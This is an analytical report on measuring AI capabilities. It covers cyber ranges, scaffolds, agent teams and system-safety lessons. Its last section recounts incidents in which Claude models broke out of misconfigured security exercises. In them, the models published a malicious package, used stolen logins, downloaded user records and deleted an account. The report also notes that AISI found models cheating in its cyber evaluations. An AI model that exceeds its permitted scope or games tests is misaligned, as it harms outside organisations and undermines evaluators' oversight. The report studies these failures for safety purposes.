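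The size of the network mattered less than the number of steps. When the researchers increased the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 by adding ordinary business systems, every model's success rate fell by around 10 percentage points. The agents also took 71% to 84% longer because they spent more time examining irrelevant machines.

The information Kimi K3 received affected its results most. It completed 15% of the ranges with only an entry address and a goal, 20% when it also had a map of the network, and 56% when the researchers also told it which services and known flaws to target and supplied the credentials it needed. Isolated challenges usually indicate roughly where the problem is, but finding it is much of the work in a real attack.

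Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect with different tests in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. Their best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 32% of the tasks in eight simulated company networks, and 46% with detailed hints. It found 16% of 110 flaws in real web applications, and 33% with hints. It found 35% of the flaws two actions from the starting page but only 11% of those six actions away. Results also varied a lot between runs. Across three attempts at the web applications, it found 28% of the flaws at least once, compared with 16% in an average attempt.

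RangeFactory also directly tests whether exploits that work separately still work in combination. An agent had already exploited each flaw in its library individually. But when Jiang and colleagues joined the flaws into attacks at random, an agent with instructions for each flaw could complete only 4% of them. One step might give the wrong kind of access for the next, or the network might block a method that had worked in isolation. When the researchers matched the steps carefully, 60% of the attacks worked. The number of exploitable flaws in a network is therefore a poor guide to how many complete attacks are possible.

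### Stronger models and harder networks

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers the clearest comparison of single-skill tests with whole-task tests. Working with OpenAI, the company tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 22 separate challenges and ten long attack scenarios.

| What Irregular tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, single challenges | 94% | 100% |
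| Finding and exploiting flaws, single challenges | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection, single challenges | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios, start to finish | 27% | 59% |

The older model was already close to the maximum on two of the three skills, so the challenges left little room to measure improvement in the newer one. The chain calculation shows how small gains in each step could double the success rate over a long scenario. But the weakest skill, avoiding detection, hardly improved, so it can't have been the bottleneck in every scenario. If each scenario had depended on one try at avoiding detection that was as hard as the single challenges, the average success rate could not have risen above 52%.

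Irregular also set 226 problems on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular's difficulty ratings were unreliable even here, as GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the problems rated hard and only 30% of those rated medium.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called "Zero Energy", which took five months to build. It has stronger security controls than the 32-step range and no planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 uninterrupted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, although it had scored within 15 points of GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's single challenges.

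Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The institute had years of results on challenges and ranges, but its forecast failed the first time it used the new test. The models formed hypotheses about the systems in front of them, designed experiments and built their own tools. Earlier ranges had not brought out this behavior, which may partly explain why the forecast was wrong. Those ranges contained planted routes, so a model could finish them without original research. End-to-end tests can therefore also miss an ability if the task does not require it.

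The result has several weaknesses as evidence about real attacks, many of them listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team or AI system responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI plans to test separately whether models can get in from outside.

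Other features of the test probably understated what the models can do. AISI used no human helper and noted that a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens (29 times the cap on the isolated challenges) and cost only $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But its deputy technology chief said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

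Liu and colleagues tested older models against active defences, adding antivirus software, decoy machines and a simulated defender to some of their ranges. The agents could often recover when the antivirus software blocked them, but they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. A competent security team might have caught them, in which case a test without defenders would count an attack as successful when it would have failed in practice. These results fit Irregular's finding that models had barely improved at avoiding detection.

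### Research carried out by AI agents

AI research is a second field where people have tried to measure both parts and wholes. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Researchers can track these ratings over time, but they can't tell from the ratings alone whether an AI could run a project, because that also depends on which tasks are bottlenecks and whether the list leaves any out.

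AI agents did well in the past year on research tasks with answers that are easy to check. This prompted speculation that AI would soon automate AI research, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Kirgis and colleagues tested the idea in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing.

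The AI agents did all of the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments, which is what most benchmarks of AI research measure. Yet they made no substantial progress on either research question. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an approach unlike their own harshly. Still, the design tests the judgement needed to decide what to try next, which easily checked tasks leave out.

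A test of this kind can be used only for a short time. Once the papers are published, later models may have been trained on them, and the test no longer measures whether a model can find the answers unaided.

### Written tests and laboratory work

In biology and chemistry, there is much better data on what models know than on whether they can complete whole tasks. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's written biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. AISI reported that by December 2025 the best models had far surpassed the biology score and were quickly catching up on chemistry. It also said that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory. It therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and troubleshoot experiments, which are larger parts of the job but not all of it.

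The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't have done. The announcement included no success rates and no comparison with people who had only books and the internet, so readers can't tell how much of the success came from the AI.

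A randomised trial could test whether a model that scores above experts on written questions also helps novices complete a whole task. Researchers would randomly assign some novices to use AI and others to use ordinary sources, then count how many in each group completed a harmless procedure from start to finish. The model could make a large difference to that number, or very little. If a novice fails at one step because of an unsteady hand or a contaminated sample, better answers to written questions may not help.

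### How often the parts predicted the whole

Eight comparisons allow a rough count. Tests of the parts pointed too high in four, too low in three, and about right in one.

| What testers compared | Parts | Whole | Forecast from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human teams, 2025 contest | About equal on easy challenges | AI far behind | Too high |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | Level with older Opus 4.5 | Too high |
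| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Too high |
| Agents on two research questions | Did all the engineering | No substantial progress | Too high |
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | 71% and 69% | 2 and 3 runs of 10 | About right |
| GPT-5.5 and a later Mythos checkpoint | Both near the maximum | 3 and 6 runs of 10 | Too low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 1 to 15 points apart | 27% and 59% | Too low |
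| Four models on RangeFactory | 9% to 40% forecast | 24% to 56% | Too low |

The count is biased because testers tend to publish surprising gaps. Some rows are also weak evidence. For example, if GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos checkpoint were equally good, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of at least three runs in ten.

All four forecasts that were too high were about how a system would compare with others, or how far it would get, on a task longer than those it had done well. Two of the three that were too low were about the difference between strong models that already scored near the maximum on single-skill tests. A team might make both errors, first seeing a model score 95% on isolated skills and overestimating what it can finish today, then seeing its successor score 98% and underestimating how much has changed.

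The end-to-end results also have problems. AISI had only two ranges in the spring of 2026, and has usually run each model on them about ten times. The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm, and they started with the attacker already inside. Scores can also include successes achieved by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, so testers need to check how a run succeeded as well as whether it did.

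## The same model inside different systems

Most of these comparisons changed the model and kept the scaffold the same, but testers can also do the reverse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing only the software around the model raised its score by 9.5 points, while papers often present a gain of two to four points from one model to the next as a meaningful advance. A developer that tests its model before release therefore also needs to know how much other people could add to its capability afterwards.

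### Where the extra ability comes from

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI sort non-model gains by what someone adds to the model. An inference gain comes from using more computing power on each attempt. A systems gain comes from a scaffold, tools or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. An asset gain comes from something only a few people have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

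One example of an inference gain is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. Google's Gemini 3 was generally stronger, but DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters for safety because a company can put safeguards around a model that it runs itself, but has little control over one that anyone can download. If a modest amount of extra computing closes the gap, a criminal can use the open model instead of trying to get past the safeguards on the stronger one. How much extra computing helps depends on the model. It did little for older models but became much more useful once developers had trained models with reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length.

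Big Sleep is an example of systems gains. Google DeepMind built it by connecting a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. A model on its own can only read the code in its prompt. With a code browser it can look up the other functions that the code calls, and with a debugger it can run the program and check whether a suspected flaw is real. Goemans and colleagues think most products built on models don't significantly extend what the models can do. They also expect simple tools to matter less as models improve, and elaborate scaffolds to matter more.

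They have only hypothetical examples of asset gains, such as a government agency that gives a model its list of undisclosed software flaws. The developer never sees the list, so it cannot test the model with it. In the RangeFactory tests, credentials and details of what to target nearly tripled Kimi K3's success rate, which gives a rough idea of how much inside information can help.

Three further sources of gains may become important later. Embodiment means giving a model a robot body, which could turn a mistake in text into a physical accident. Continual learning would let a model keep changing after release. Diffusion means very many people using the same few models, so that one subtle defect appears everywhere at once. In practice, gains from different sources also combine. An agent that hunts for software flaws, for example, needs a good scaffold to recognise them and a large budget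 to look in enough places.

### Counting gains in training compute

It is hard to compare a calculator that adds ten points on a mathematics test with a browser that adds five on a test of general knowledge. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into training compute. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches some score once it has the calculator, and a model without a calculator would need an amount C′ to reach the same score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

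C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the calculator improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing the model's training compute more than 20-fold. There was no significant gain on translation, even with the translator.

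Scaffolds could produce gains too. A program called LATS lets a model try several solutions, test them and build on the most promising. With it, GPT-3.5 outperformed a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

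The measure becomes unreliable when larger models barely improve on a test. For a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues had scores for only two models without LATS. GPT-4 was 15 points ahead of GPT-3.5, which suggested that every 15 points required ten times as much compute. LATS added 39 points compared with an earlier scaffold, so its gain was 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4 had been only 10 points ahead, LATS's gain would have been nearly 8,000. A scaffold can thus look more powerful because larger models improve little on the test. When a bare model cannot do a task at all, as is true of most agent work, the measure is meaningless.

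Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, and use it to suggest how large asset gains might be. The survey's nearest match to that figure is probably Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Its estimated gain was equivalent to 1,700 times the training compute on one hard mathematics benchmark, but only 5 times on an easier one. Davidson and colleagues themselves called some of the estimates in this group implausibly high, and scientific papers are not classified. The thousandfold figure is therefore weak evidence about what classified data would add.

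### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

The strongest recent claim that the scaffold matters more than the model comes from AISLE, a security startup that reported that small open models could recognise the flaws Mythos Preview had found. In April 2026 its founder, Stanislav Fort, described the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* and concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but Fort published the full transcripts and a frank list of limitations.

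AISLE gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the exact function that contained a flaw Anthropic had showcased. The prompt explained what the function did and sometimes hinted at what to look for. The models answered in a single response, without tools. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Their results differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and one of the others called the code robust.

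After publication, a reader noticed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then gave six models three tries each at the repaired function, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions. A model that nearly always answers "vulnerable" will flag nearly all flawed code, whether or not it can recognize the flaw.

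The main objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search by giving the models the right function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one with a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but raises a false alarm on 5% of safe functions would report about 500 problems, of which one is real. Repaired code is probably harder to recognise as safe than ordinary code, so 12 in 18 overstates the usual rate of false alarms, but even a much lower rate would make the real flaw hard to pick out. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do in an autonomous scan. He replies that a good scaffold narrows the search before the model reads closely, and that Anthropic's own scaffold ranks files in this way. That is a fair description of such systems, but AISLE did not test whether a small model could do the ranking or check its own suspicions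 by running the code.

The experiment also did not require a working attack. Fort asked the models how they would get around a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None proposed the same solution, and several proposed others that nobody tested. He suggests that this creative step may be where the stronger model really differs, which fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws.

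AISLE's ordinary work is better evidence for its claim. Since mid-2025, its system has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects. It used models from several companies, and Fort reports that Anthropic's did not consistently do best. These results show that a good scaffold with widely available models can find flaws in real software, but not how much the company's own security experts contributed or whether the system would have found more with Mythos Preview.

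### Whose capability is it?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* observes that when a model succeeds inside a scaffold, people treat the score as a property of the model when comparing models, of the benchmark when tracking progress in the field, and of the whole agent when deciding whether to use it.

Credit for a gain often cannot be divided between the model and the scaffold, even in principle. In the 32-step chain, raising the model's reliability from 60% to 90% per step raises the success rate from almost nothing to 3%. Giving the weaker model a loop with three tries per step raises it to 12%. Doing both raises it to 97%, so more than 80 points of the gain require both improvements. The gain credited to each therefore depends on the order in which they are made, with the loop adding 94 points if it comes last and the model upgrade adding 85 if it does.

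For safety, the more useful question is what happens when one part changes and who could make that change. If the system still succeeds with a downloadable model, limiting access to the strongest model will not prevent that success. If it still succeeds with a standard public scaffold, the developer should have been able to find the capability before release. Settling AISLE's dispute with Anthropic's account would take four runs on the same unsearched software, with Mythos Preview and a small model each tested in both companies' scaffolds. Fort's experiment used no scaffold, so it provides none of these runs.

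Even a well-designed swap can mislead. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it fully. A careless tester would have blamed the low score on the scaffold or the model instead of the connection. The paper also argues that researchers should run the same model in the same scaffold twice before crediting a difference to the scaffold, because results vary between runs. Scaffolds do have real effects, but these depend on the model, and a scaffold that helps one model can hold back another.

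### When agents work in groups

A scaffold can also contain other agents, or an agent can hire them from another company. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes how narrow systems might become dangerous together. For example, one might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules, and a third work out how to make them. By repeatedly proposing and testing compounds, the three could design dangerous chemicals far better than any of them could alone.

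Hammond and colleagues call this topic speculative. It is the only kind of risk in their report without a case study, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced agents. But the chemical example had some basis. Davidson and colleagues noted that by 2023 researchers had connected several instances of GPT-4 to laboratory robots, and that the system could look up a procedure, write code for the equipment and make several known substances. It still relied on human handlers. Making a known drug is also much easier than inventing a poison.

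*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do any task that people routinely do. It suggests that such a system might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. In the paper's example of producing a financial report, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary.

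Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork could form gradually, as people add specialists and agree on common standards for agents to communicate. It could also form suddenly if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator, because the specialists would already be there and the old orchestrator would have been the bottleneck. There might be no clear moment when the patchwork arrives. They propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a broad range of subjects. To check this, somebody would have to test each member separately as well as the network, and the members may belong to different firms.

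Groups of agents are not reliably better than one, however. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs, using nine models and six benchmarks. Depending on the design, the agents in a team worked separately and pooled their answers, debated with each other, reported to an orchestrator, or both debated and reported to an orchestrator. Every design had the same tools and total budget. This table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

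| Kind of task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect was almost zero. Teams did best on financial analysis, a task much like the example Tomašev and colleagues chose, because several agents can study filings, news and operations at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object, while a team used its budget on assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. By this reasoning, a group of agents would help more with searching thousands of files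 for a flaw than with carrying out one long attack, though Kim and colleagues did not test either.

Even the finance result falls short of a full patchwork, since a single agent completed a third of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also tried mixing models of different strengths on web research. Compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored about 13 points lower on average, and mixed teams that debated scored about two points higher. But these were all general models, whereas a patchwork depends on specialists with different skills.

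The researchers then tried to predict a team's success from the model's general ability, the task, and measurements of how the agents had communicated. Their equation explained about 37% of the variation in configurations they had not used to fit it. A simpler equation, which used only the model's general score, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the communication measurements added almost nothing to the forecast.

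The full equation picked the best design in 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 54% for a method that used only the model's ability. Those configurations came from the same benchmarks and nine models, though. When the researchers applied the equation to three newer models on web research, it predicted each time that the team combining debate with an orchestrator would win, and each time another team did better. It also predicted that each model would succeed 52% of the time when working alone, but the actual rates were 45%, 36% and 34%.

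The three models had identical scores on the index of general ability used in the equation, but their results differed by up to 11 points when they worked alone. In their best teams, they scored between 48% and 50%. Neither the index nor the single-agent test would have predicted that result.

Extra agents tended to help only when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up better than any other in the statistical checks. A tester can therefore learn something about a team by testing one member. But the budgets averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, against tens of millions in AISI's attack simulations, and messages between agents use up a small budget quickly. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks each. Teams of current models with large budgets may behave differently.

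### Does the model still set the ceiling?

The main objection to focusing on scaffolds and groups is that the model still limits what they can achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that well-known successes such as Big Sleep used models at or near the frontier. Testing the model is also the easiest option, because one set of results provides some information about every product that uses it.

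The largest recent comparison seems at first to support the objection. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The models' average success rates ranged from 19% to 63%, while the scaffolds' averages ranged only from 43% to 45%. Several members of the team help to maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds, but its average was nearly the same as those of three others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which combined results from many benchmarks, found that the gap between the best and worst models was about five times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

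Averages hide a good deal, however. These are some of the success rates from ShellBench, in per cent.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
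| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 36.6 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 |

*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a way to divide the variation in such a table between the model, the scaffold, the pairing of the two, and chance. By this method, the model accounts for about 96% of the variation among the 11 ShellBench models that ran in every scaffold. The scaffold accounts for less than half a per cent, and particular pairings, along with some chance, for the remaining 4%. But that result depends on which models are in the table. Among the four strongest, the model accounts for only about 15%, and the scaffold and its pairing with the model account for nearly all of the rest. Each score comes from 900 attempts, so chance can explain only a small part of the variation.

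Some of the scaffold's effect has little to do with ability. ShellBench fails an answer that misses any one of its criteria. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed only because they had not named the files they used. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. The omission is a real defect in an office assistant, but failing a model for it in a test of whether it could plan an attack would be falsely reassuring.

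Goemans and colleagues reply that the most capable systems are not the only ones that matter. Even if those systems still depend on the best models, more people can do dangerous things as cheap and open models improve. They want governments and companies to look at systems in addition to testing models. ShellBench results suggest that ordinary scaffolds can improve a weaker model only so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 39.2% in its best scaffold, well below GPT-6 Astra's score in its worst. But a criminal with an open model doesn't have to match the frontier, as long as the model is good enough for the crime.

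There is no strong evidence that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds and found that stronger models' results varied less between scaffolds on a lenient measure of success. That pattern disappeared when the researchers counted only perfect results.

A tester who used only Claude Code would have scored GPT-6 Astra nearly eight points below Claude Fable 5.2, while one who used only Pi would have scored it four points above. Taking each model's best score across the five products would have put the four leading models within two points of each other, at 64% to 65%. This is still a test of the model, and it requires only more runs. It would not reveal what a specialised scaffold could add, because all five are general-purpose products, which Koc and colleagues ran with the default tools.

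## Failures that no single part explains

Testing a model in several scaffolds gives a better estimate of what it can do, but little information about how the system around it might cause harm. Accident investigators have long known that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts is broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded from such cases that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts.

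A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but that does not make it safe. A pump that starts whenever the computer sends a signal is reliable, but it will flood the building if the signal comes while a pipe is disconnected. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, distinguished accidents in which parts fail from "system accidents", which arise from interactions between parts and can happen even when every part works. She later told Control, a trade magazine, that more and more accidents "are occurring even though nothing failed". She attributed this to complexity and tight coupling, which lets a problem in one part spread quickly to others.

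Leveson's remedy is to treat safety as a matter of control. She identifies the states a system must never enter and what keeps it out of them, whereas a reliability engineer measures how often each part fails and adds spares. *System safety* (2018), a commentary on her work, explains that she still counts broken parts as one cause of accidents among several. Spare parts can also add problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the two versions.

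The approach grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole missile. Problems at the boundaries between components could therefore go unnoticed.

### The Mars Polar Lander

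NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 during its descent. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to signal touchdown, and the software would then switch off the descent engines. It had to do so within 50 milliseconds, because thrust after touchdown could tip the lander over. The engineers knew the sensors could also send a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface.

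The software most likely stored one of these false signals. At 40 metres it began to act on the sensor data, found a touchdown already recorded, and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles an hour, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine.

Mars Polar Lander's sensors behaved as the engineers expected, and its engines followed the software's commands. The software was supposed to ignore premature touchdown signals, but the written requirement did not describe those from the unfolding legs, and the programmers did not allow for them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that no test plan called for checking whether the software could withstand such brief signals.

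The software was the broken part, and feeding it a short false signal on a test bench would have exposed the fault, but somebody had to know that the test was worth running. The people who understood the sensors had that knowledge, and the people who wrote the software needed it. For this reason, Leveson's chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* treats communication as central to designing modern systems, which may involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

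The accident is also weaker evidence for end-to-end testing than it first appears, because the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, did run a full-scale test of the landing gear before launch. Spaceflight Now reports that a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, so they sent no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. When NASA later tested a similar lander, the sensors gave false signals in four of five trials, a problem the wiring error had hidden in the original test.

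This explanation is uncertain because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. The review board found compelling evidence for early engine shutdown but could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

### From spacecraft to chatbots

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, applied Leveson's argument to AI testing. Older industries could assess a whole process by examining each step and adding up the ways it might fail, but Weidinger and colleagues think this does not work where people and software have a lot of freedom in how they interact. They propose evaluating AI at three layers: the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its effects on society.

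For example, a capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the product and how clearly it labels its output, so researchers have to study people using the product. Wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news, depend on whether a society has institutions that check facts. A model that is wrong 2% of the time could do little harm as a drafting tool for professional fact-checkers and a lot of harm as a source of medical advice.

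A part that developers add for safety can also cause harm in use. Weidinger and colleagues note that filters for toxic language can remove a disproportionate amount of text from some groups. Their framework helps testers notice what they have left out, but it does not show how often testers would misjudge risk by relying on capability tests alone. It also dates from 2023, and by "AI system" they meant a model that was ready to go into a product, perhaps with fine-tuning and filters. The same questions are more pressing for an assistant with passwords and a browser.

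Neumann and Singh trace the interactions through a chain of suppliers. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a mental health chatbot provided by their employer. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer's server passes a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a reply to match. The employee's passing remark leads to a formal report on them.

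Every step is defensible. The database found relevant messages, a crisis detector should err on the side of caution, and the model followed the plan it received. An end-to-end test would reveal the bad outcome, but the proposed audits of the cascade would have to determine which of the companies should change something. The example is invented to illustrate a mechanism and isn't evidence that any employer's chatbot has done this.

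### Security exercises on the open internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, as in AISI's challenges. They were told in their prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the exercises, knew that a misconfiguration had left it connected.

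| Model | What else was odd about the exercise | How the model misjudged its situation | What deterred it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document named a software package that did not yet exist on a public registry | Treated the real internet as a simulation | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Recognised a real company but assumed it had permission | An explicit note prohibiting access |
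| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet | A working command for giving up |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Not tested |

Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It published a malicious package under the missing name, and 15 outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of these systems exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database. The registry removed the package within an hour. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

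Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend). By September the company had changed its mind, because the models had explained away evidence that they could interpret correctly. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, clear statements that the systems were real appeared in the model's written reasoning at about 1% of its actions.

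Researchers replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added stronger evidence that the system was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

Reminders about the rules became less effective after a few turns. When researchers inserted a message saying that only the named machines were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed it. A component test of whether the model obeys a limit on its scope would probably have put the message last and given a reassuring score, though the runs themselves lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

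Statements about permission changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model engaged the real company's site in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to 23% with a banner marking access as not permitted, and to zero with a direct note from the operator.

The exercises themselves pushed the models to go beyond the test environment. In replays where the internal research model had a working way to give up, it always abandoned its task within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked every attempt.

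The organisations contributed to the failures. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody checked the connections beforehand or monitored the logs during the tests. The earliest incident was in January, but Anthropic began its review only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's pre-release audits had never included a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

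A training decision probably mattered too. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked the way. The company released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

As with the lander, some of these choices were reasonable on their own. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, which is safe in a sealed network. An open connection would have mattered much less with the safeguards on, since Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters also react to the instructions for a hacking exercise, so the test could not have run with them on. Safety therefore depended on the network being sealed, and nobody checked that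 it was.

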